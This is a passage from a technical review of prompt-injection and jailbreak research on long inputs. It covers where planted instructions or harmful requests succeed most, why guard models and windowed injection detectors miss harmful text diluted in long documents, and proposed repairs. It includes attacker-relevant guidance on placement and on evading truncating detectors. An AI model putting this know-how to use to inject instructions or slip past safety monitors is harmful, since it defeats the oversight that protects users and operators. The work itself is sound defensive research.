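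The main experiments cover six open models with three to eight billion parameters, together with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues compared several wordings of the planted instruction, and the wording strongly affected the results on the two commercial models. GPT-4.1 let unqualified candidates through in 18 per cent of cases when given a plain instruction, and in 98 per cent when the message claimed to come from someone in authority. In code review, GPT-4o approved 27 per cent of the changes with or without the plain instruction, and 89 per cent with the message from a supposed authority.

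Newer models are also vulnerable. Averaged over the four tasks, the authority message succeeded 61 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6, compared with 8 per cent with no attack. On Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, it succeeded 98 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent with no attack.

Results on the real documents were mostly similar, except that the authority message succeeded on all 100 synthetic résumés but only 42 per cent of the real ones. The synthetic candidates may already have been closer to qualifying, since the model passed 7 per cent of them and none of the real ones when there was no attack.

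Adding harmless text did not protect the model. When Liu and colleagues supplied only a paper's abstract, the attack succeeded 92 per cent of the time, rising to 93 per cent with two more sections. They report 98 per cent for full papers, which matches their average over all four tasks, but their separate result for paper review is 100 per cent. Whichever full-paper figure is used, the attack remained as effective when the planted instruction was a much smaller share of the input. Dilution is therefore mainly a problem for the scanner, and the model can still follow an instruction that makes up a fraction of 1 per cent of its input.

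The position test used the authority message on the synthetic documents. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Résumé screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Averaged over the tasks, the attack succeeded 77 per cent of the time when the hostile text was at the front of the document and 89 per cent of the time when it was in the middle or at the end.

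Most of that difference comes from code review, where the 34-point gap is far too large to be chance. The 8-point gap in paper review is probably real too. The email gap could be noise, since each figure is based on 100 documents. Résumé screening can't show whether position matters, because the attack always succeeds there. A weaker planted instruction might have shown a difference.

The three positions differed in section type as well as distance from the start. In a paper, they were the introduction, the methods section and the conclusion. In the email task, the middle position was inside an attachment, and in a résumé the end position was a footnote. A model might give more weight to a conclusion than to an introduction, wherever each appeared. The code-review test shows the effect of position more clearly because it compared the first line, a middle line and the last line. It also had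 the largest gap.

The position results seem to come from only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the default model in Liu and colleagues' experiments, because the figures for the end match that model's main results. Larger models might behave differently. Liu and colleagues suggest that an instruction late in a document is less likely to be overridden by the legitimate instructions before it. Text at the end is also closest to the model's reply, which could explain the result too, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

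### Other position tests with planted instructions

An earlier benchmark also found that planted instructions worked best at the end, but it ranked the other two positions differently. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIPIA, a set of emails, web pages, tables, news articles and programming questions with planted instructions. The outside text averaged about 1,900 tokens. On the four models compared for position, planted instructions succeeded most often at the end, then at the beginning, and least often in the middle. These results follow the U-shape seen in the question-answering tests. Yi and colleagues suggest that models learn to expect instructions at the end because training examples usually put them there.

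Agents offer a more varied test because they read many kinds of text during one job. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, kept the wording of the planted instruction fixed and placed it at the start, middle or end of the text the agent was reading. The table shows how often agents carried out the planted instruction, counting only the runs in which they read it.

| Kind of work | Model | Start | Middle | End |
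|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Office workflow | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |

Text at the end had the highest rate each time, but only the tool-use gap is large. In coding, the three rates are within two points of one another, and Guo and colleagues report them without margins of error.

The kind of text around the instruction often mattered more than its place within that text. When GPT-5.4 worked on code, it followed the planted instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in a project's README or to-do file as when it was in a code or data file. People write READMEs and to-do files to tell programmers what to do, so an instruction looks more natural there. In the tool-use tests, GPT-4o obeyed instructions on web pages and in reviews 55 to 64 per cent of the time, depending on the subject, but obeyed those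 in emails only 19 to 36 per cent of the time. The email row in *LongPIBench* therefore calls for caution, because the middle position was in a different kind of text from the other two.

Guo and colleagues attribute the advantage of the end to recency, since the planted text is then closest to the agent's next action. If recency alone explained the advantage, an instruction should also work better in a document that the agent reads late in the job. They tested this in the office-workflow setting by varying the order in which the agent read its sources, and over 1,440 runs the order made little difference. The two results are compatible if an agent usually acts soon after reading each item, because the end of every item is then close to an action, whether the agent reads it early or late.

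*ToolHazard* (2026), another study of agents, found that planted text worked more often in the later fields of a tool's response, which agrees with the other results. Its finding on timing was different, because the text also worked more often when the agent met it at an early step of the job. This may be because the agent then has more steps left to carry out the instruction.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports the reverse of the U-shape for text meant to plant something in an agent's long-term memory. On Kimi-K2.6, the success rate was 6 per cent at the very beginning of the document, 61, 58 and 53 per cent at three places inside it, and 3 per cent at the very end. A second, stricter measure gave lower rates with the same pattern. GPT-5.5 was much more resistant, with success rates of 3 to 8 per cent across all positions, and its highest rates were also inside the document.

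These runs used spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text so the model can tell it apart, and an attack adapted to that defence. Text beside the marked boundary may look more obviously foreign than text in the body, but the runs cannot confirm this because all of them had the defence switched on. They do show that a defence's designers should measure the effect of position again with the defence in place, since the weakest point may have moved.

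### When the hostile text is the request

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* that position had the opposite effect when the attacker was the user. The forbidden request was in ordinary words, and the rest of the prompt was long, harmless text on a related subject. They used 80 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and a classifier judged whether each reply complied.

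Longer harmless text greatly raised the success rate on some models. With the request in front, the rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.7 per cent with no added text to 58.8 per cent. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it rose from 23.7 to 42.5 per cent, and on Gemini 2.0 Flash only from 23 to 29 per cent. On a Mistral model it fell slightly, from 58 to 54.5 per cent. Mistral refused less often as the text grew longer, but it became worse at doing what the request asked.

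Shah and colleagues then fixed the length at about 20,000 tokens and moved the request through the text. On both Llama and Qwen, the attack succeeded most often when the request was at the front. On Llama, the success rate and the share of replies that were not refusals both fell steadily as the request moved towards the end.

When the harmful request was in the middle of the text, Qwen refused least often but also gave the fewest harmful answers. It probably overlooked the request, so it neither refused nor complied. This is the lost-in-the-middle effect, which here happened to make the model safer. When the request was at the end, Qwen found it easily and refused more often.

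The effect also appeared in a web-browsing agent running on GPT-4o. The harmful goal succeeded more often when placed at the start of the agent's prompt than at the end, after the page contents and the list of earlier actions.

The researchers propose two causes. A model may give more weight to nearby tokens as it writes, so a distant request is less likely to trigger a refusal. Safety training may also contribute, because its examples usually place the refusal immediately after the harmful request, and a request followed by 20,000 harmless tokens would be unlike those examples. Neither cause has direct evidence yet. The sentence connecting the request to the text also changed slightly with position, which could explain some of the effect.

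In a contrary observation from the same paper, OpenAI's o3 refused a harmful side task every time it came in the user's opening message, but carried it out when the user gave it several turns into the job. The evidence is a few example runs. The agent was also already working on a legitimate task when it received the later request, so more than the position had changed.

### Does a competing task explain the difference?

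Differences between models cannot easily explain why one attack works best late and the other early. The position test in *LongPIBench* seems to have used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model on which Shah and colleagues found the front strongest, and the inputs were similar in length. On GPT-4o, too, planted instructions worked better at the end in the tool-use tests, while the harmful goal worked better at the front in the browser tests.

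A more promising explanation is that the two kinds of text face different obstacles. A planted instruction competes with the user's task and succeeds only if the model gives it enough weight, so placing it close to the reply should help. A harmful request surrounded by harmless text is the only request in the prompt, so the model will probably try to deal with it wherever it is, as long as it notices it. The main obstacle is refusal, which distance from the reply seems to weaken more than it weakens the model's understanding of the request.

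If competition with the user's task matters, a planted instruction should succeed less often when that task comes after it. BIPIA offers some support for this. Its question-answering prompts end with the user's question, while its summarisation prompts have no instruction after the document. Averaged over 25 models, planted instructions succeeded 20 per cent of the time in summarisation and 6 to 8 per cent in the three kinds of question answering. Yi and colleagues suggest that the layout causes this gap. The tasks themselves could also produce it, because a summary draws on the whole document, whereas a question directs the model to one part.

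A more direct test gives the idea little support. One defence in *LongPIBench* repeats the user's task after the document, and it lowered the attack's average success rate only from 98 to 96 per cent. If the idea were right, a rival instruction in the last position should have lowered it further. However, the attack was so strong that a moderate effect might not have been visible, so a weaker planted instruction would make a better test.

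The explanation also implies that a harmful instruction should behave like any other planted instruction when there is a competing one. This fits the tests by Guo and colleagues, where planted instructions to do things like transfer money without authorisation or leak private data still worked best at the end. Refusal played little part, at least on GPT-4o. When that model read a planted instruction and the attack failed, it had ignored the instruction in 81 per cent of cases and refused it in less than 1 per cent.

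The table sorts the main results by whether the text had a rival and whether a model ought to refuse it.

| | Competes with the user's task | Nothing competes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable as a request | Middle and end stronger than front (Liu and colleagues) | No consistent effect, in short prompts (Elder and colleagues) |
| Should be refused | End strongest, clearly so only in tool use (Guo and colleagues) | Front strongest (Shah and colleagues) |

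The pattern fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the four studies differ in their models, prompt lengths and measures of success. The evidence in the upper right-hand cell is especially weak, since results from ten rules in a short prompt are little evidence of how a model treats an ordinary request among 20,000 tokens. A proper test would use one model and one set of long documents, and would vary whether there is a user's task, whether it comes before or after the document, and how harmful the repositioned text is.

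An instruction's closeness to the reply could also explain the results in the left-hand column, without any competition between instructions. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, clean reviews weakened a planted one even though they contained no instructions, so distance alone can reduce an instruction's effect.

Shah and colleagues recommend that applications place the user's query after any long document. This seems sensible against both kinds of attack, because models refuse harmful requests more often when they appear near the end, and may be more likely to follow a legitimate query there instead of planted text. It helps less against a user who writes a long message, because the application can move the message only as a whole.

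### Whether the model reads the text at all

The experiments so far tested models that had already been given the hostile text. In many applications, a search system first decides which documents the model will see, and an agent may decide which files to open. An instruction that the model never sees cannot succeed. Guo and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and to-do files in fewer than 5 per cent of its coding runs, compared with 77 to 88 per cent for code and data files.

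The search system usually uses an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system converts the user's question the same way and selects the documents whose lists are closest to the question's list.

Position can affect this ranking because one list has to represent a whole document, and embedding models have a maximum input length. If the limit is 512 tokens and the system cuts off the rest, only the first 2.6 per cent of a 20,000-token document affects its rank. A passage that answers the user's question perfectly has no effect if it is on page ten, but on page one it might bring the whole document to the top, including anything planted elsewhere in it.

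A longer limit makes the effect less abrupt but doesn't remove it. The relevant passage is still a small part of the text that the list represents, so its influence is diluted, much as a planted instruction's is in a scanner. Many embedding models are also transformers, and they may not weight the beginning, middle and end of a document equally.

Many systems avoid the problem by splitting documents and ranking each piece separately. Liu, Lin and colleagues used Wikipedia in pieces of at most 100 tokens for their question-answering tests. At that size, a 20,000-token document would give at least 200 pieces. A planted instruction then reaches the model only if its piece ranks highly, or if the system passes on the whole document once any piece matches. A 60-token instruction would fill most of its piece and leave little room for text that resembles the user's question.

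The chance that an attack succeeds is the chance that the model reads the planted text multiplied by the chance that it then obeys it. Suppose a search system returns the opening piece of a document for 60 per cent of questions and the closing piece for 30 per cent, because openings tend to state the subject. These retrieval rates are invented, but the obedience rates can come from the tool-use results above, 39.5 per cent at the start and 51.2 per cent at the end. The attack would then succeed for 24 per cent of questions from the opening piece and 15 per cent from the closing piece, so an attacker would do better to plant the text at the front, even though the model is more likely to obey text it reads at the end.

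Ranking also affects where the text ends up in the prompt. Liu, Lin and colleagues arranged the other passages from most to least relevant, as a search engine does. An application built this way puts the best match at the front. Passages far down the ranking added little to the answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy rose by only about 1.5 percentage points with 50 retrieved passages instead of 20. Planted instructions low in the ranking can still do harm, since the attack by Wang and colleagues worked in nearly any order.

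According to the review in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, position bias has little effect in practical retrieval systems, at least on question answering. Misleading passages occupy the favoured positions about as often as useful ones do, so the gains and losses roughly cancel. This reasoning may not apply to planted instructions. The clean passages around them usually contain no commands, so there are no competing instructions whose gains from a favoured position would offset the attacker's.

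## Guard models that read the whole input at once

A guard model that reads the whole input at once gives a single verdict on it, so a short harmful passage in a long prompt may have too little influence to change the verdict. The main model can still follow a planted instruction that makes up a tiny share of the same input.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Many guard models follow a design that Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Llama Guard*. They trained Llama-2-7B to classify text. Its prompt contains an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's replies, a numbered list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and the format of the answer. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token. After "unsafe", it lists the categories that the text violates.

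The verdict is therefore an ordinary next-token prediction. At the last token of the prompt, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The verdict depends on

margin = logit(unsafe) − logit(safe),

and a positive margin gives "unsafe". If all other tokens have negligible probability, a margin of 2 corresponds to an 88 per cent probability of "unsafe", and a margin of −2 to 12 per cent. A developer who wants fewer misses can flag text at a lower probability, at the cost of more false alarms.

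The guard can use information from the text only if attention carries it to that last token, and it is trained little on doing this over long distances. Inan and colleagues built their 13,997 labelled examples from the first message of each conversation and trained on sequences of at most 4,096 tokens. The 20,000-token document in the running example is about five times that length.

### The arithmetic of dilution

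The 60 planted tokens make up 0.3 per cent of the document. How much this matters depends on how the scanner combines its evidence. Suppose a scanner averages the scores of all tokens and flags any text whose average is above zero. Clean tokens score −1 and planted tokens +5. If someone adds the planted text to a 200-token email, the average is (60 × 5 − 200) / 260 = 0.38, and the scanner flags it. In the 20,000-token document, the average is (60 × 5 − 19,940) / 20,000 = −0.98, close to the −1 of a clean document. Each planted token would have to score more than 332 for the scanner to flag the document.

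Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that work on a language model's internal activations. A probe that averaged its scores across tokens missed 14 per cent of short attack requests, but 99 per cent when the request came with a huge amount of harmless code. The clean prompts in that second test averaged over 900,000 tokens.

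Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids dilution, because clean tokens cannot lower it. However, any one of the 19,940 clean tokens can then cause a false alarm. One probe of this kind missed 0.4 per cent of the long attacks but flagged 7.8 per cent of clean long prompts, and a larger version flagged 82 per cent of them. Kramár and colleagues got a better balance by averaging the scores over every stretch of ten tokens and taking the highest average. That probe missed 3 per cent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of the clean prompts.

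A guard model can do better than a plain average because attention can give some tokens more weight than others. If each planted token gets *w* times the weight of a clean one, the planted text's share of the attention is

60*w* / (60*w* + number of clean tokens).

With *w* = 10, the planted text gets 75 per cent of the attention in the email but only 2.9 per cent in the document. It would need a *w* of about 332 to get half the attention in the document. A real guard has many layers and can combine information in more complicated ways, so this calculation shows why dilution is likely but cannot predict how severe it will be.

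### The SafetyNIAH test

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured the effect on real guards using SafetyNIAH, a test that appeared in August 2026 ("NIAH" is short for "needle in a haystack"). They collected short user prompts and model responses, some harmful and some safe, from 17 existing benchmarks. They surrounded each sample with harmless text from English Wikipedia and checked whether the guard still labelled it correctly.

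Chen and colleagues varied the total input length from 256 to 32,768 words, doubling it at each step. They put the sample at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between, and chose the surrounding text either at random or for its similarity to the sample. The set contains 30,400 inputs, including 2,200 harmful ones at each length. The running example, at about 15,000 words, is close to the 16,384-word step.

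Adding harmless text makes the input longer and reduces the harmful share, so a miss on this set could be due to either change. The researchers therefore built a second set by repeating each harmful sample until it filled the required length, which made the inputs longer but kept them entirely harmful.

The table shows results for the 13 guards when the surrounding text is harmless. The two Qwen3Guard models each have a strict and a loose setting, and the table gives results for the strict one.

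| Guard | Harmful caught, 256 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words | Safe flagged, 256 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 81% | 79% | 69% | 19% | 20% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 87% | 74% | 50% | 33% | 22% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88% | 63% | 50% | 45% | 19% | 11% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 88% | 80% | 63% | 33% | 15% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83% | 70% | 50% | 32% | 11% | 5% |
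| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64% | 17% | 22% | 25% | 8% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 85% | 69% | 28% | 18% | 22% | 5% |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 78% | 37% | 14% | 17% | 14% | 46% |
| NemotronReasoning-4B | 77% | 24% | 20% | 15% | 11% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 26% | 16% | 15% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 56% | 9% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 1% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 14% | 2% | 0% | 16% | 43% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

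On average, the guards caught 76 per cent of harmful samples at 256 words, 33 per cent at 16,384 and 25 per cent at 32,768. Both NemotronGuard versions and Llama Guard 4 recovered slightly at the longer lengths, although Chen and colleagues describe the decline as continuous for every guard. At about the length of the running example, the best guard caught nearly four in five harmful samples, while ShieldGemma caught none.

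When the harmful sample was repeated to fill the input, the average fell only from 85 to 68 per cent, compared with a drop of 51 points when harmless text was used. The researchers conclude that dilution is the main cause of the decline. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of dilution somewhat, because repeating the sample removes the effect of position as well as dilution. The guard has many copies to detect, and one of them is always close to the verdict.

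Grouping the inputs by their share of harmful text gives a similar result. The guards caught 74 per cent of the harmful prompts and 84 per cent of the harmful responses when harmful text made up at least half the words. They caught 32 and 34 per cent when it made up less than 0.5 per cent, as in the running example.

### Errors in both directions

Nine of the 13 guards flagged fewer safe samples as the text grew longer. On these guards, harmless surrounding text seems to make a "safe" verdict more likely whatever the sample contains. Lowering the flagging threshold for long inputs might therefore catch some of the harmful samples they miss, though Chen and colleagues do not report testing this.

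The other four guards sometimes failed to give an answer in the required format. At 32,768 words, WildGuard failed in 40 per cent of cases, NemotronGuardV3 in 36 per cent and the other two in about 7 per cent. Chen and colleagues counted every such answer as wrong, whether the sample was harmful or safe, which explains most of the apparent false alarms from WildGuard and NemotronGuardV3. An application that blocked any input without a readable verdict would catch more harmful inputs, but would also block many clean documents.

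The false positive rates may not carry over to ordinary documents. Some of the safe samples come from benchmarks of innocent requests that look dangerous, which makes false alarms more likely than in everyday use. But Chen and colleagues also ran the Wikipedia text through several of the same guards beforehand and discarded any passage that one of them flagged, which makes false alarms less likely than on unfiltered text such as an office's documents.

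### Where guards miss most

Guards caught more harmful samples at the two ends of the input than at the three positions in between. For user prompts, this gap grew from 7 percentage points at 256 words to 31 at 16,384. It then narrowed at the greatest length, mainly because detection at the end fell from 55 to 31 per cent. For model responses, guards detected harmful samples best at the start at every length, and did about as badly at the end as in the middle.

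Three guards were especially weak when the adversarial text was in the middle of the prompt, with differences between positions of 38 to 44 points at 8,192 and 16,384 words. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard varied little with position. WildGuard and ShieldGemma also varied little, but only because they missed nearly everything.

Guards' weakness in the middle of the input could help an attacker, since injected instructions in *LongPIBench* worked as well there as at the end. But the harmful samples in SafetyNIAH are more like the forbidden requests of Shah and colleagues than like those instructions. On Llama and Qwen, the forbidden requests worked best at the front, where guards do comparatively well. An attacker may therefore have to choose between the position that works best on the model and the one that best avoids the guard.

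The subject of the surrounding text had a smaller effect. Guards caught 2 to 4 percentage points more when the subject was related. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the guard sensitive to the risk, but they do not test this.

### What fails inside the guard

Chen and colleagues examined six guards to find out why detection falls. They first looked at attention from the last token of the prompt, where the verdict forms. As prompts grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of that attention going to the harmful sample fell by a factor of three to five, while the share going to the surrounding text rose. This decline is much smaller than the 128-fold increase in length, so the harmful text evidently still receives disproportionate attention, but not enough to preserve the verdict.

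The margin between "unsafe" and "safe" shrank at the same time, and on several guards it was often negative at the longest input length. When the harmful sample was repeated throughout the input, attention to it did not fall and the margin showed no general decline. Across the six guards and eight lengths, attention, margin and detection also rose and fell together after the researchers adjusted for length, with correlations of 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and detection. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations do not prove causation.

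Attention in each layer is divided among several parallel parts called heads. The 5 per cent of heads that attended most to the harmful sample provided 28 to 52 per cent of all the attention it received. These heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, and largely the same ones were already prominent in the general models from which the guards were trained. Guard training seems to have strengthened these heads rather than created them.

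The researchers tested causation more directly with two interventions on inputs of 8,192 words or more. When they hid everything except the harmful sample and the template, detection rose from 48 to 70 per cent. When they left the same amount of random harmless text visible instead, the guards still output "unsafe" 24 per cent of the time. This suggests that some detections on long inputs are false alarms, although hiding most of an input may itself make a guard less reliable.

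The second intervention increased the selected heads' attention to the harmful sample. Multiplying it by eight raised detection by 6.4 percentage points, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The selected heads therefore contribute to detection, but increasing their attention recovered less than a third as much detection as hiding the other text did.

### A repair without retraining

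Chen and colleagues propose two fixes that leave the guard's parameters unchanged. The first splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, so that harmful text makes up a larger share of what the guard reads at once. The guard checks each piece, and the whole input is flagged if it judges any piece unsafe. The second, called attention-head sharpening, keeps the input whole and makes the selected heads put even more weight on the tokens to which they already give the most weight.

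Sharpening divides a head's attention scores by a number τ between 0 and 1 before the model converts them into weights. This increases the differences between tokens without needing to know which text is harmful. Setting τ = 0.5 squares the ratio between two tokens' weights. In the running example, if each planted token had 10 times the weight of a clean one before sharpening, it would have 100 times the weight afterwards, and the planted text's share of that head's attention would rise from 2.9 to 23 per cent.

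The best settings vary with length, so the complete method uses a lookup table for each guard:

1. Run the guard normally, and accept the verdict if it is "unsafe".
2. Otherwise, look up the setting that worked best on development data for inputs of this length and type, prompt or response. For some inputs the table prescribes no repair.
3. Run the guard again with that setting and use the new verdict.

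The results below are averages over the six guards. The F1 score combines the share of harmful inputs caught with the share of flags that were correct.

| | No repair | Splitting | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on SafetyNIAH | 65% | 82% | 76% |
| Safe samples flagged on SafetyNIAH | 17% | 29% | 22% |
| Requests hidden by Shah and colleagues' method caught | 65% | 81% | 75% |
| Tokens processed at 16,384 words | 1× | 2.9× | 1.7× |

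Splitting helped most on long inputs. Without a repair, F1 on SafetyNIAH fell from 83 per cent at the shortest length to 40 per cent at the longest, while with splitting it fell only from 85 to 79 per cent. The weakest guards gained most. Over five test sets, splitting improved the two NemotronGuard versions by about 40 points and Qwen3Guard by less than 2, but did not improve PolyGuard.

False alarms are the main drawback of splitting, because a single wrongly flagged piece is enough to flag a clean document. At 16,384 words, pieces of 512 words caused false alarms on 30 per cent of safe inputs, and pieces of 64 words on 64 per cent. An office that processes 10,000 documents a day, 10 of them attacked, would get nearly 3,000 false alarms a day at the lower rate. The lookup table avoids the worst settings, but its overall false-alarm rate of 29 per cent would still be impractical if every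 flag blocked a document. Sharpening causes fewer false alarms, but it requires access to the guard's attention, so it cannot be used with a closed guard.

### Independent evidence

The detailed results by length and position, the attention-head explanation and the repairs all come from this one study. The researchers repeated the main test with chat conversations, program code and Chinese text as the harmless material, and detection fell by 33 to 41 percentage points. The effect is therefore unlikely to be specific to English Wikipedia, but the samples and guards came from the same study.

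*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general models used as guards. The researchers added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries, as a search system might. On average, this changed the verdict for 11 per cent of queries, and 72 per cent of those changes were from right to wrong. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 3 per cent for the most consistent guard to 24 per cent for Llama Guard 4.

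They also found that adding one passage caused most of the changed verdicts, and that increasing the number to ten changed few more. This is hard to explain by dilution alone. Llama Guard 3 was largely unaffected by the additional passages, whereas in SafetyNIAH its detection rate fell from 66 to 38 per cent between 256 and 1,024 words. The layout may account for some of the difference, because She and colleagues combined the query and passages in a standard template, which may have made the query easier to find than a sample buried in an article.

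Part of the problem may instead be that even a small amount of harmless, informative text makes the whole input look safe. When She and colleagues added passages to 1,569 safe queries, most of the changed verdicts corrected false alarms, which fits this explanation. Telling the guards to ignore the passages made three of the five guards change their verdicts less often, but for four of the five, a larger share of the changes were for the worse.

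Dilution also appears in general models not trained as guards. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three small models a numbered list of sentences and asked which were hateful, offensive or toxic. With the number of harmful sentences fixed, the models found fewer of them as the researchers added harmless ones. Harmful sentences at the beginning were generally the easiest to find, but on Llama-3 those at the end were the hardest, unlike in SafetyNIAH. These position tests used only 1,500 tokens, a quarter of them harmful, so they are a poor guide to how well models find a single harmful passage in a long document.

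Larger models may mostly avoid the problem. Kramár and colleagues also asked general Gemini models to classify the very long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6 per cent of the attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13 per cent, about the same as or slightly better than on a different set of short attacks. The smaller Flash Lite missed 55 per cent of the long attacks and 11 per cent of the short ones. The harmful request was always at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code, so the test may not have covered the positions where the models do worst. Running a second large model on every input can double the cost of the service.

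Even a guard that copes with length may add less protection than its detection rate suggests. According to *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), guards are weakest on the requests the main model would answer, because the guard and the model both rely on how bluntly the user words a request. Llama Guard 3 looked acceptable on the full benchmark but let through 19 in 20 of those requests.

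## Detectors that read a long input in windows

Most injection detectors can read only 512 tokens at a time, or about 380 words. The 20,000-token document in the running example is about 39 times that length. Splitting the input was an optional fix for the guard models, but a 512-token detector needs it to cover the whole document. The developer has to choose which stretches of text the detector reads and how to combine their scores, and a poor choice lets planted text pass because of its position.

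### Small classifiers

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* is a typical injection detector. Its two versions have 86 million and 22 million parameters, while most guards in the SafetyNIAH test have several billion. It belongs to the BERT family of models, which classify text rather than continue it. These models have no causal mask, so every token can attend to the text before and after it. The developer passes in text with no prompt around it, and the model labels it "benign" or "malicious".

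Meta's model card for the smaller version, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, defines a text as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first Prompt Guard also had a label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because it was too broad to be useful. An ordinary sentence such as "Recommend this supplier" in a brochure is therefore probably outside the detector's scope, however the developer divides the document.

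*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares fifteen released detectors, using the settings in their documentation. (This is a different Liu from the one who was lead author on *LongPIBench*.) The detectors have between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Ten read 512 tokens at a time, one reads 1,024 and four read 2,048.

### Truncation, segments and overlap

The simplest way to handle a long input is truncation, where the detector reads the first window and ignores the rest. Eleven of the fifteen detectors work this way. If the 60 planted tokens were equally likely to start anywhere in the document, a 512-token detector would read all of them in 2 per cent of cases, and a 2,048-token detector in 10 per cent. An attacker who controls the document can improve on these odds by placing the tokens after the first page. This does little to weaken the attack, since the planted instructions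 in *LongPIBench* worked at least as well in the middle and at the end as at the front.

Developers may truncate input without intending to. One popular detector has a 512-token window, and Liu lists it among those that cut off any text beyond the window. The usage example in its documentation, Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner*, passes in the full text as one piece. *Prompt Injection Scanner* also notes that a different matching mode might improve accuracy on longer prompts.

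Meta recommends splitting a longer prompt into segments and scanning them in parallel. The 20,000-token document splits into 40 segments, the last with only 32 tokens. The detector now reads the whole document, and the planted text makes up 12 per cent of its segment instead of 0.3 per cent of the document.

However, a boundary between segments can fall inside the planted text. If the text is *L* tokens long and placed at random, the chance of a split is about (*L* − 1)/512, or 12 per cent for 60 tokens. The paper-review version of the message from a supposed authority in *LongPIBench* is about 130 words, or roughly 170 tokens, so a boundary would split it about a third of the time. The detector may still recognise one of the parts, since the larger one contains at least half the message.

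Overlapping windows avoid most of these splits. F5's *Prompt Guard*, an experimental add-on that runs Meta's detector inside a commercial gateway, uses windows of 512 tokens by default and starts a new one every 256 tokens, a distance called the stride. With this stride the document needs 78 windows, so the detector does about twice as much work as with separate segments.

F5 warns customers not to use the add-on in production. By default, the add-on does not check system or assistant messages, so hostile text in either would pass wherever it appeared.

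A long input then has many scores, and detectors usually take the highest, because averaging would dilute the signal again. Averaging makes more sense when the signal runs through the whole text. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), which tests whether detectors can recognise AI-written Chinese, averages the scores of 512-token windows, probably for this reason. It also adds a window aligned with the end of the text if the regular windows don't reach it, a precaution that any windowed detector needs.

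### How much overlap is enough

Suppose each window has *w* tokens and the stride is *s*. A planted text begins at some token, and the nearest window start at or before that token is at most *s* − 1 tokens earlier. That window therefore contains at least *w* − (*s* − 1) tokens from the beginning of the planted text onwards. A planted text is sure to lie whole in some window only if its length is at most

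*w* − *s* + 1.

For 512-token windows with a stride of 256, the limit is 257 tokens, so both the 60-token instruction and the longer authority message fit. For segments that don't overlap (*s* = *w*), the limit is one token. Sheltron has a 1,024-token window and a stride of 768, so its limit is also 257 tokens. It needs only 26 windows to cover the document, but each contains twice as much clean text, which dilutes the planted part.

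Seeing the whole planted text is neither necessary nor sufficient for a detector to catch it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examined instructions planted in documents of at most 206 tokens. Every document fitted in a 512-token window, so more overlap between windows could not have helped, yet the detectors still passed some of the attacks with high confidence.

### False alarms across many windows

With the highest-score rule, one wrongly flagged window is enough to flag a clean document. Let *a* be the chance that the detector flags a clean window. It passes a clean window with probability 1 − *a*. If the errors are independent, it passes all *m* windows of a clean document with probability (1 − *a*)^*m*, and so flags the document with probability

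1 − (1 − *a*)^*m*.

If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean windows, it will wrongly flag 33 per cent of clean documents that are 40 windows long. To keep the rate for these documents at 1 per cent, it could flag only about 0.025 per cent of clean windows, or one in 4,000.

The table compares the methods on the 20,000-token document.

| Method | Windows | Longest text sure to lie whole in a window | Clean documents flagged if *a* = 1% | *a* needed to flag 1% of clean documents |
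|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 512 tokens only | 1 | No guarantee after the first window | 1% | 1% |
| Separate 512-token segments | 40 | 1 token | 33% | 0.025% |
| 512 tokens, stride 256 | 78 | 257 tokens | 54% | 0.013% |
| 1,024 tokens, stride 768 | 26 | 257 tokens | 23% | 0.039% |

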